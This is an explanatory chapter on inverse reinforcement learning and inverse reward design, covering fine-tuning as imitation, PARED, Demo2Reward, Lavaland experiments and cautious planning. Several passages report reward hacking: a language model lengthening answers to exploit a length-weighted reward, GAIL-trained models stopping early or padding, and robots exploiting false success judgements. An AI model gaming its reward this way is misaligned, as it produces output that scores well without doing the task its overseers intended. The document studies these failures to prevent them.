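
### Why fine-tuning on example answers is imitation

Barnes and Markus Wulfmeier, both from the Google Maps team, later worked on IRL for language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer.

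In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train a model on example answers by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey, write the objective as

minimize −E[log π(y | x)]

where x is a prompt, y is the expert's answer and π is the model. The minimum is the model whose answers have the same probabilities as the expert's.

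During fine-tuning the model continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own, so errors could accumulate as they do for a cloned driving policy. The evidence that this harms language models is mixed. Zeng and colleagues cite a recent analysis in which cloning did not get worse on longer tasks if training reached the exact minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a model normally can't take back a token it has written. In their toy maze, practice raised an agent's success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return to its path after a slip, but made no clear difference when it couldn't.

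To infer a reward from the same answers, Zeng and colleagues require the model to be the best policy for some reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / κ) / Z(x)

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula weighted by the starting model's probabilities. Training alternates between two steps. First, the model answers the same prompts as the expert, and the algorithm adjusts the reward so that the expert's answers score higher than the model's. Then reinforcement learning trains the model to increase that reward. The procedure resembles training on preference comparisons, except that the expert's answer is always treated as the better one, so nobody has to judge the pairs.

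If the reward r can be any function, the extra requirement alone changes nothing. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, while the expert gives each half the time. A reward that scores the good answer higher by κ · ln 4, or about 1.39κ, reproduces the expert exactly, but so does perfect supervised fine-tuning. Any advantage over imitation must therefore come from limiting what the reward can express, training on the model's own answers, or reusing the reward elsewhere.

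### More variety, with modest gains in quality

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a version of IRL that costs little more than fine-tuning. They rewrote an existing method, IQLearn, so that it minimizes

−log π(a | s) + λ · (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′))²

averaged over the tokens in the expert's answers. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, v is the estimated value of a state, and the expression in brackets is the reward implied by the model's choices. Like Ng and Russell's linear program, the method favours small rewards, and λ sets how strongly. With λ = 0 it becomes supervised fine-tuning.

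This version needs only the expert's answers, so the model doesn't have to write its own, which would have added 443 milliseconds to each update of the smallest model. Without that step, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. For the largest model with published timings, an update took about 30% longer than fine-tuning.

The researchers tested T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarizing, school mathematics and translation. The quality gains were generally small. On the largest dataset, which had 285 million English-to-German examples, the BLEU score rose from 32.3 to 34.6 at the value of λ that did best on separate development data. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The gain in variety was clearer, with the T5 models' answers resembling one another less than after fine-tuning. Variety could help later training by giving human judges more distinct answers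 to compare, but Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test this.

They also checked whether the inferred reward tracked quality, using a version in which the model's own answers made up 10% of the data. Its rank correlation with standard quality scores reached 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for mathematics, too low to rely on for picking out correct solutions. The mathematics score depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every token.

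GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, was hard to train. When the discriminator's rewards were negative, a model could avoid them by ending its answer immediately. When the rewards were positive, the model often wrote until it reached the length limit. On T5, GAIL worked only when training started from a fine-tuned model, and the researchers found it very difficult to stabilize on PaLM 2.

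Zeng and colleagues report a larger gain from the alternating procedure. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on a set of example conversations, and trained it further on the same conversations. They compared IRL with SPIN, which also contrasts the expert's answers with the model's own but adjusts the model directly, without a separate reward. The scores are from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

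| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.37 | – |
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| IRL with a separate reward | 6.33 | 6.60 |

Most of the first-round gain did not require an explicit reward, since SPIN gained nearly as much without one. The explicit reward mattered in the second round, when SPIN's score collapsed and IRL's rose slightly. One run on 80 questions is not enough to tell how often this difference would recur.

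### PARED and a reward made of eight features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested a reward simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each complete answer by eight features: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five automatically identified topics, and length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. It estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration, and the reward is log D. An answer with D = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with D = 0.1 gets −2.3.

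This discriminator can do no better than guess when the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same average for all 44 terms. PARED therefore extends Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature totals to the features' squares and products. It cannot learn anything the eight features leave out, such as whether an answer is true, except where the two quality scores happen to reflect it.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own discriminator. Given a random pair of one demonstration and one answer from GPT-OSS-20B, the discriminator ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Some of this probably reflected differences in style between the two models, since the figure was 68% when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstration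 instructions and one without.

The simplest use of the reward is reranking, in which a model writes several answers and the one with the highest reward is chosen. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt, and a third model judged the top-scoring answer against a random one from the rest. Excluding ties, the top answer won 63% of the time for children but only 54% for adults, and the 95% confidence interval for adults included 50%. The 16 answers were often similar, so there was little to choose between them.

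The second use is on-policy training, in which a model learns from rewards for its own new answers. As the model changes, PARED refits the discriminator to the model's recent answers. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version, again leaving out ties. The first two result columns use the adult and child demonstrations, and the third uses 4,000 answers by DeepSeek-V3.2 to prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback.

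| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 85.8% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Average of the two quality scores, without fine-tuning | 72.4% | 68.4% | – |
| Average of the two quality scores, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% | – |
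| Direct preference optimization after fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% | – |

PARED improved every fine-tuned model, although Gemma's answers improved only for children, not for adults. PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning on Qwen with the main dataset, made no clear difference on Gemma, and did better on UltraFeedback. With only 500 demonstrations, Qwen's win rate was 57.9% with fine-tuning alone, 64.6% with PARED alone and 65.5% with both. PARED therefore seems most useful when demonstrations are scarce or have already been used for fine-tuning.

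The last row tests whether PARED needed its explicit reward. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward, and here the favoured answer was always the demonstration. It scored 82.0% on Qwen against PARED's 85.8%, and the confidence intervals overlap. PARED's lead was wider on Gemma, but the rejected answers there came from Qwen, which probably put direct preference optimization at a disadvantage.

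PARED infers its reward weights from demonstrations. On Gemma, with or without fine-tuning, it did worse than a hand-written reward that averages the two quality scores. On the fine-tuned Qwen model, PARED did better than the averaged reward, which did worse than fine-tuning alone.

An explicit reward helped the researchers diagnose reward hacking. When they stopped refitting the discriminator, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The answers grew because length had a large positive weight in the reward for both audiences. They eventually scored higher than the demonstrations, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%. With refitting, answers stayed near 650 tokens. Removing length from the features also prevented the reward hacking, and refitting then made little difference.

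During PARED training, Qwen's win rate rose even though the distance between the features of its answers and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled, so closer imitation does not explain the gains after fine-tuning. A single model judged all the answers, and a bias toward certain styles may account for part of the improvement. The confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

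### Rewards from models that watch video

A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can provide a robot's reward by judging from a recording whether the task succeeded. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) show in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that this can fail badly without adjustment. On a nut-fitting task, the model often reported success too early, and a robot trained on its judgements collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

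Their method, Demo2Reward, uses three to ten demonstrations to improve the model's written instructions. A person labels the moments at which the task is complete. A second vision-language model sees examples of wrong judgements and proposes new wording, which the method keeps if it increases

share of failures judged correctly + 0.01 × share of successes judged correctly

The weight is small because a robot can learn to exploit a false report of success, whereas a missed success mainly slows learning. But an instruction that makes the model always answer "failure" scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times in the simulated tasks and kept the best result.

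When a simulated robot had to pick up and place a can, the new instructions cut false reports of success from 26% to 0, but the share of true successes recognised also fell, from 100% to 69%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so training robots on the new rewards is a better test. In most of the simulated tasks, robots learned more successfully with the new rewards than with the original instructions. A real robot learning to put a lid on a pot with the new rewards did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions.

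Demo2Reward needs far fewer demonstrations than most IRL methods because the vision-language model can already roughly recognize success. Unlike IRL, it also needs a person to label success. The reward is written in plain English, but reading it is not a reliable check. One successful instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it as red when the gripper lined up with it.

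## Treating a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted

The designer who left lava out of the delivery robot's reward still supplied sound information about dirt and grass. Following the reward literally would take the robot through the lava, but ignoring it would leave the robot with no information about what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design (IRD) to avoid both problems. The robot infers what the designer probably wanted from the reward they wrote and the field they wrote it for.

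Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. A written reward is therefore good evidence of what its designer wants in those settings, but little or no evidence of what they want elsewhere. If the training field had no lava, a lava weight of −10 would have led to the same behaviour as the designer's weight of 0, so the robot should consider both equally likely.

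People interpret each other's instructions in a similar way, by considering what else the speaker could have said and in what situation.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

IRD builds on an earlier description of the designer's job, called the reward design problem. It has four parts:

- the true objective, which the designer knows at least implicitly
- the training environment, which is a Markov decision process without a reward function
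- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model, which predicts what a robot will do in the training environment under each proxy.

The designer's task is to pick the proxy reward that leads the robot to the highest true score in the training environment. Earlier researchers used this description to study robots with limited abilities, which sometimes perform better with a reward that differs from the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to designers with limited abilities, who make mistakes.

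In the inverse problem, the robot knows the proxy objective that the designer chose but not the true objective. It also has a set of candidates for the true objective and has to work out how probable each one is.

In an interview with Filan (2021), lead author Dylan Hadfield-Menell described what the training environment might be in practice. A company that makes household robots could fill a warehouse with mock living rooms and have engineers adjust the reward until the robots behaved well there. The company would then know exactly which settings the reward had been tested in. In other cases the designer only imagines the environment, and the robot has to estimate it, much as a new employee has to guess which situations a manager had in mind when giving an instruction.

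### From a proxy to a posterior

Write φₚ for the average feature totals of a robot that follows proxy p in the training environment. IRD assumes that a designer whose true weights are w writes proxy p with probability

P(p | w) = exp(β · w · φₚ) / Z(w)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the available proxies as the options. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φ_q) over every proxy q that the designer could have written. The posterior is

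P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φₚ) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior, meaning the probability that the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy.

Suppose the robot's prior gives equal probability to true grass weights of −2 and −0.5, and β is 1. The designer can write a grass weight of 0 or −2, and writes −2. On the training field, a weight of 0 would send the robot across the grass, while −2 keeps it on the dirt. The designer is therefore choosing between the same two routes as the demonstrator in the earlier Bayesian IRL example, and the posterior probability that the true weight is −2 is again 84%.

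The answer changes if the designer had more options. With a choice of 0, −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10, five of the six proxies lead to the dirt route, so a careless designer would probably have written one of those five anyway. The posterior probability of −2 then falls to 65%. The result of IRD therefore depends on which rewards the engineer assumes the designer was choosing between.

The proxy's weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce. This protects the robot from the 0 that the designer never thought about, but it also discards weights the designer chose deliberately. Suppose a designer remembers lava and gives it a weight of −10, but never tests the robot on a field that contains any. IRD treats that −10 as uninformative too. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a designer who notices such a gap should add the missing element to the training environment, which would make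 the weight count.

The robot also needs an accurate record of where the designer tested the reward. Suppose the record wrongly lists the field of dirt and lava as the training field, and the candidates for the lava weight are −10, 0 and +10. The robot would then treat the missing lava penalty as deliberate. If the designer was choosing among proxies, one leading to each route, the probability of −10 would drop from one in three to about one in 18 million.

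### Why the normalizing constant is hard to compute

Z(w) measures how well the designer's other options would have served a person with objective w. Without it, the robot would favour any candidate that gives the observed behaviour a high score, even if that candidate doesn't explain the designer's choice. For example, a 20-point bonus for reaching the drop-off point raises the scores of both routes equally, so it gives the designer no reason to prefer one proxy to another. A robot that ignored Z(w) would consider the candidate with this bonus about 485 million times as probable as the same candidate without it.

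The usual constant in a Bayesian calculation sums the probabilities of all the candidate objectives. Sampling methods can ignore it because it is the same for every candidate. Z(w) sums over proxies instead, and its value differs between candidates, so it can't be left out. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2017) published alongside the paper, one reviewer mistook Z(w) for the usual constant and feared "substantial confusion" at the core of the method, but raised no further objection after the researchers explained the difference.

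Computing Z(w) exactly is impossible when the weights can take any value, because the number of possible proxies is infinite. Including each proxy also takes a lot of computation, because finding φ_q requires solving a planning problem to work out how a robot would behave under q. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried two approximations.

The simpler one draws a sample of N proxies at random and replaces Z(w) with

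exp(β · w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β · w · φᵢ)

where φᵢ are the feature totals under the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w are those of a robot that follows the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, explains the cost. The computer solves one planning problem for each sampled proxy and can reuse those answers, but it must solve another for every candidate objective it considers.

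Including a term for the candidate itself makes a small sample more reliable. Suppose the sample contains five proxies that all lead to the dirt route. The sum then treats the designer as having had no way to send the robot across the grass, so the robot learns nothing from a dirt-route proxy, and the two grass weights, −0.5 and −2, stay at 50% each. A robot that followed the −0.5 candidate would cross the grass, and adding that candidate's term raises the probability of −2 to 61%. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this works because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is usually close to the whole sum, and no behaviour scores higher under w than that of a robot following w.

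### Pretending that the proxy was a set of demonstrations

The other approximation compares the robot's behaviour with every trajectory it could have taken, instead of with the behaviour that every other proxy would have produced. The posterior becomes

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w · φₚ) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β

with the sum running over all trajectories ξ in the training environment. The expression in square brackets is the probability that maximum-entropy IRL gives to a demonstration with feature totals φₚ. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such demonstrations.

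The robot plans with the proxy reward in the training environment, records its own feature totals, and runs IRL as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. An engineer who trusts the designer more sets a higher β. In the grass example, a grass weight of −2 has a probability of 84% after one demonstration and more than 99.9% after five.

Even if a proxy reward carries only as much information as demonstrations, writing one can help because some tasks are very hard to demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which nobody could operate by controlling each motor directly. A designer can instead choose a few weights, let a planner move the arm, and see whether the result looks right.

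In both approximations, as in the exact posterior, adding a constant to every measurement of a feature in the training environment leaves the probabilities unchanged, because all the designer's options shift by the same amount. This property is desirable, but it causes problems when the robot starts to plan.

### Planning on the average and planning for the worst

In the example of the delivery robot on a field of dirt and lava, suppose the weights of moves and grass are settled and the robot starts with three equally likely candidates for the lava weight: −10, 0 and +10. No route on the training field crosses lava, so all three predict the designer's choice equally well and remain equally likely.

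| Candidate lava weight | Probability | Dirt route | Lava route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | −8 | −24 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −8 | −4 |
| +10 | 1/3 | −8 | +16 |
| Average | – | −8 | −4 |
| Worst case | – | −8 | −24 |

A robot that maximizes the average score takes the lava route, which averages −4, against −8 for the alternative. It has correctly inferred that the value of lava is unknown, but it behaves exactly like a robot that follows the proxy literally, because averaging the candidates discards the spread between −10 and +10.

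Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

maximize over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

Here the robot compares −8 with −24 and takes the dirt route. It avoids lava because the evidence does not rule out that lava is bad, even though the robot has not learned that it is.

The result still depends on the prior, which is the only source of the robot's beliefs about lava. If the prior allowed lava weights only between −1 and +1, the lava route would score −6 at worst and the robot would cross the lava. The NeurIPS reviewers also asked what an engineer should do about the prior, and IRD provides no general answer. At the least, the candidates must include penalties as severe as the harm the engineer wants the robot to avoid.

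The number of samples also affects how cautious the robot is. If lava weights between −10 and +10 are all equally likely, a sampled weight has a 40% chance of being below −2, the level at which the dirt route becomes better. A robot that draws five samples has an 8% chance of drawing none below −2 and driving through the lava. With ten samples, the chance is 0.6%. Because the robot plans for the worst weight it sampled, choosing the sample size partly means choosing how much risk to accept.

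Filan raised the standard objection with Hadfield-Menell, that a rational agent should maximize its expected score. Hadfield-Menell agreed that unknown terrain could be good. For all the robot knows, the lava might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its goal. But he defended caution as a rough substitute for knowledge the prior lacks, since the prior treats very good and very bad surprises as equally likely. A robot that maximizes its expected score can also be cautious if its prior puts more weight on bad surprises. If the three possible lava weights had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, their average would be −2.5, the lava route would score −9, and the robot would take the dirt. Changing the prior seems the better solution when engineers know how often surprises are harmful, but they rarely do.

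### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning "totally failed", and that he took a long time to find out why. The minimum over the sampled rewards depended on arbitrary constants in those rewards.

The same failure can occur with the delivery robot. Suppose an engineer records lava as the number of lava cells minus 2, so that the lava route counts as 0 and the dirt route as −2. The routes, the posterior and the average plan stay the same. But the lava route now scores −4 under every candidate, while the dirt route scores +12, −8 or −28, depending on the candidate. A worst-case planner therefore chooses the lava route, because its worst score is −4 and the dirt route's is −28.

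Scores from different candidates are comparable only if they share a reference point. The robot therefore subtracts a separate number cᵢ from each candidate's scores:

maximize over ξ: minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices of cᵢ. The table shows how each would affect the delivery robot if reaching the drop-off point were worth 20 points.

| What each candidate's scores are measured against | Dirt route, worst case | Lava route, worst case | Robot takes |
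|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the starting point | +12 | −4 | Dirt |
| What the robot did in training | 0 | −16 | Dirt |
| All the routes now available | −24 | −16 | Lava |

The reference point determines what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure. If scores are measured against the starting point, a robot that can't find an acceptable route stays where it is. In the example, it would not move if lava covered every route, since −4 is worse than 0. If scores are measured against training, the robot tries to repeat the mix of features it produced there. The two reference points lead to the same choices here because the candidates disagree only about lava, but the choices can differ when the candidates also disagree about something else, such as the value of a delivery.

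The third option subtracts the logarithm of Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)), so that a route's score becomes the log of its probability under maximum-entropy IRL. This roughly compares each route with the best one available, so it counts missed opportunities as losses. The robot crosses the lava because the dirt route falls 24 points short of the best route if lava is worth +10, while the lava route falls only 16 points short if lava is worth −10.

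Engineers can't leave this choice to the robot. Hadfield-Menell explains that if a machine should behave differently when it doesn't know what to do, they have to tell it what to do in that case.

They must also decide whether to choose the worst candidate reward function once per trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new to the robot, and the robot has sampled two candidates. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives the reverse. Over the whole trajectory, the two cells total 0 under either candidate. If the robot uses the worst candidate at each step, it counts −10 for each cell, for a total of −20. The stepwise version may combine worst cases that can't both be true, but it works with fewer samples because no single sample has to assign low rewards to every new terrain. It also lets the robot use ordinary planning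 methods, since each state again has its own reward.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a family of randomly generated grid maps on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The robot's true objective was to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which it entered at least one lava cell.

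In the first two tests, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One test repeated the delivery robot's problem, with a lava feature that never appeared in training. The other modeled reward hacking by giving the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, and the proxy relied on the first sensor.

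IRD handles the two sensors the same way it handles an unknown terrain. If the target is worth 1, the designer could have put all the weight on the first sensor, all of it on the second, or half on each, and the robot would have behaved identically in training. A real target scores 1 under all three weightings. A lava cell that only the first sensor mistakes for a target scores 1, 0 and 0.5, before any penalty for looking like grass. A worst-case planner therefore prefers the place where both sensors report a target.

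The other two tests were more realistic because the robot had no feature identifying the terrain. Instead, each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain type. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. To turn these values into a proxy reward, the researchers either fitted a linear function to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, or trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached the values to its outputs.

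In the tests with terrain features, robots using IRD entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally, whether the problem was an omission or a misleading sensor. The results with raw observations were similar, even though the robot had no lava feature to be unsure about. Many linear functions fitted the three known terrains, and some gave low scores to the unfamiliar observations that lava produced.

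The classifier made the problem much harder for every method. It had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, so on a map with several lava cells there was a good chance it would label at least one a target. IRD also did worse because it searched for a linear reward over the raw numbers, while the training behaviour came from a robot that planned using the classifier's labels, which no linear function reproduces exactly. Engineers who want a robot to notice unfamiliar things should therefore avoid forcing its observations into familiar categories before inference begins.

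These experiments are a proof of concept. The main measure does not record whether the robot reached the target or how far out of its way it went, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing six combinations of settings in the first two Lavaland tests, so the later success there partly reflects that choice. Finding the minimum at each step made the largest difference, and training behaviour was the best reference point. They attribute the second finding to the test maps being so similar to the training maps that a familiar route was usually open.

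In the 2017 tests, the proxy rewards with terrain features were random, and the researchers set the others themselves. A NeurIPS reviewer who recommended the paper asked for a real-world test with a human designer. The results show that the inference works when its assumption about designers holds, but they provide no evidence that the assumption is true.

### Caution that also avoids good things

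Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case planner avoids every unfamiliar thing, even a giant pot of gold. How much harm this caution does depends on the task. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that sees a strange object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner can carry on. Even a car can be too cautious, for example by never joining a busy motorway.

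Their method, called BROIL, lets the engineer choose a point between the two extremes. It works with any posterior over rewards, including one from IRD, and maximizes

λ × average score + (1 − λ) × average score in the worst cases

The second average, called conditional value at risk, covers only a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The engineer chooses λ, the weight on the overall average, between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, the lava route averages −4 overall and −24 in the worst 10% of cases, so its combined score is −24 + 20λ. This beats the dirt route's −8 only if λ is above 0.8, which means the robot crosses lava only if the engineer gives average performance more than four times the weight of the worst cases.

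Brown and colleagues can also use a demonstrator's performance as the baseline for measuring the robot's. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which describes a later version of the method, shows why this is useful. Copying the demonstrator is the safe choice where the robot is unsure about the reward, but the robot can do better by departing from the demonstration where it is confident that some states are good or bad.

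Current research still uses the same contrast between average and cautious planning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid in which one tile of unknown reward lies on a short cut to the goal. The demonstrations fit either going through the tile or going around it. A planner that used the average reward valued the short cut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the average lowered the short cut's value to 2.7, and the planner took the detour.

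Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without modelling the designer at all. They start with a reference policy, which is some existing way of doing the task, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations where that policy takes the robot. The new policy then maximizes its score under the least favourable reward that fits this assumption. The calculation reduces to maximizing

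r · A − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − A²)

Here A is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in what they do and where they go. With r = 0.6, a policy with A = 1 and χ² = 1.25 scores 0.2, so its true reward is at least 0.2 standard deviations better than the reference policy's if the assumption holds. If χ² rises to 2 while A stays at 1, the score falls to −0.2, and the robot might do worse than the reference policy.

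The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. If that policy never crossed lava, the assumption doesn't limit how bad lava could be, so the robot has the same reason to avoid it as under IRD. Liu and colleagues also use the reference policy as a baseline by giving all the possible rewards the same average under it. In all five environments they tried, their method achieved better worst-case results than an earlier one that followed a single proxy and penalised departures from the reference policy. The engineer no longer has to list the proxies a designer could have written, but has to supply r, and nobody can directly measure a correlation with an unknown objective.

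A robot could also ask whether the unfamiliar thing is gold or lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea.

### Linear rewards, planning costs and biased designers

Caution protects the robot only if the candidates include one close to the true objective. IRD's candidates are weighted sums of features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that these may not be able to express what the designer wants. Their example is a robot that perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue.

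This could go badly wrong. Suppose the target is pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red. On a screen, yellow is the sum of red and green, so any weighted sum of the colours scores the target as lava plus grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every candidate that fits the known terrains then makes lava more attractive than the target. The robot's posterior would look certain despite being wrong about lava, and worst-case planning can't help because no candidate penalises it.

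The method is practical only for small problems because it has to solve the task repeatedly, which is quick on a small grid but slow when a single training run takes days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested using approximate planners or training a network to predict the behaviour that a reward would produce. Either would add errors, since the robot learns about the objective only through that predicted behaviour.

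The assumption about designers is harder to fix. IRD allows for mistakes but treats them as random, with worse mistakes less likely. The experiment by Booth and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that real mistakes follow patterns, such as neglecting how rewards add up over time. Suppose IRD were given the reward from that experiment that favoured drinking forever, with the same grid as the training environment. The robot would work out that the reward leads to endless drinking, treat this as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and conclude that drinking was probably the goal, with more confidence the higher β was.

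IRD therefore corrects for settings the designer didn't consider, but not for failures in the settings they did. Watching the robot in training would catch the endless drinking. The method depends on designers testing their rewards in this way and rejecting those that produce bad behaviour. More drafts from the same person don't necessarily help either. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards written for several environments and assumes that their errors are unrelated, but a designer who misunderstands how rewards add up is likely to repeat the mistake in every draft.

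## Asking the designer for more drafts and answers

A cautious delivery robot avoids lava only because it doesn't know what reward lava should have, and better planning can't tell it. The designer can provide this information by writing more draft reward functions, choosing between drafts that the robot proposes, or revising a draft after seeing where it fails.

### A separate reward for each environment

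Designers who test a reward in several environments usually look for one set of weights that works in all of them, but a change that corrects the robot in one environment often makes it behave badly in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and have the robot infer a common one.

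Suppose the designer has two fields, the move weight is −1 and the true grass weight is −2. In Field 1, the usual training field, the dirt route is best, and any grass weight below −1 produces it. In Field 2, the dirt route takes 12 moves, while the grass route takes 4 moves and crosses 3 grass cells. The grass route is best, and any grass weight above −2.67 produces it.

| Grass weight | Route on field 1 | Route on field 2 |
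|---|---|---|
| −10, written for field 1 | Dirt (right) | Dirt (wrong) |
| 0, written for field 2 | Grass (wrong) | Grass (right) |
| −5, the average of the two | Dirt (right) | Dirt (wrong) |

Each draft produces the right behaviour on its own field, but neither draft works on both fields, and their average doesn't either. Together, the two behaviours imply that the true weight is between −2.67 and −1.

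The robot combines the drafts by multiplying their IRD likelihoods:

P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(p₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(pₙ | w, Mₙ)

Here pᵢ is the designer's draft for environment Mᵢ. Suppose grass weights of −0.5, −2 and −5 start out equally likely, β is 1, and the designer has one proxy available for each route. The two drafts change the probabilities to 18%, 82% and 0.1%. The robot then plans with the average weight, −1.74, which gives the right route on both fields.

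Two user studies compared this process with writing one reward for all the environments at once. In the first, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set weights for the terrains in five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights that controlled how close a simulated robot arm with seven joints came to a person's head, their torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both processes. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and the resulting robots' shortfall from the best possible reward in new environments was 69.8% smaller. Participants also found writing separate rewards easier, giving it an average rating of 5.49 in the grid-world study, compared with 2.35 for writing a single reward.

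Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the rewards that participants had written for all the environments at once. Separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

The advantage of writing separate rewards depends on how the task divides. In further grid-world experiments, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contained all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one, and when each contained only two, the trade-offs were simple with either method. Separate rewards clearly saved time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

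In all these experiments, participants saw the path they were supposed to produce. A real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like in each environment, and may decide inconsistently. Somebody also has to choose the environments, and if none of them contains lava, the combined posterior is as uncertain about lava as before.

### Picking the most informative question

A designer's final draft shows what they consider best, but not how they would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for software that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The best flight in her test set is a nonstop daytime one for $7, and she adjusts the reward until the software picks it. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the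 omission never makes the software pick the wrong flight. IRD cannot infer from her reward that she dislikes overnight flights, since the $7 flight is best whether or not she does.

The software can learn about Alice's preferences by asking her to choose between two reward functions, even if both are wrong. Suppose both ignore layovers, but one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike and Alice chooses the second reward function, she must be willing to pay at least about $2 to avoid flying overnight.

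To pick a question, the software calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

expected information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the software knew the objective r, averaged over the posterior for r. Subtracting it gives a low score to questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the designer has no reason to prefer either option.

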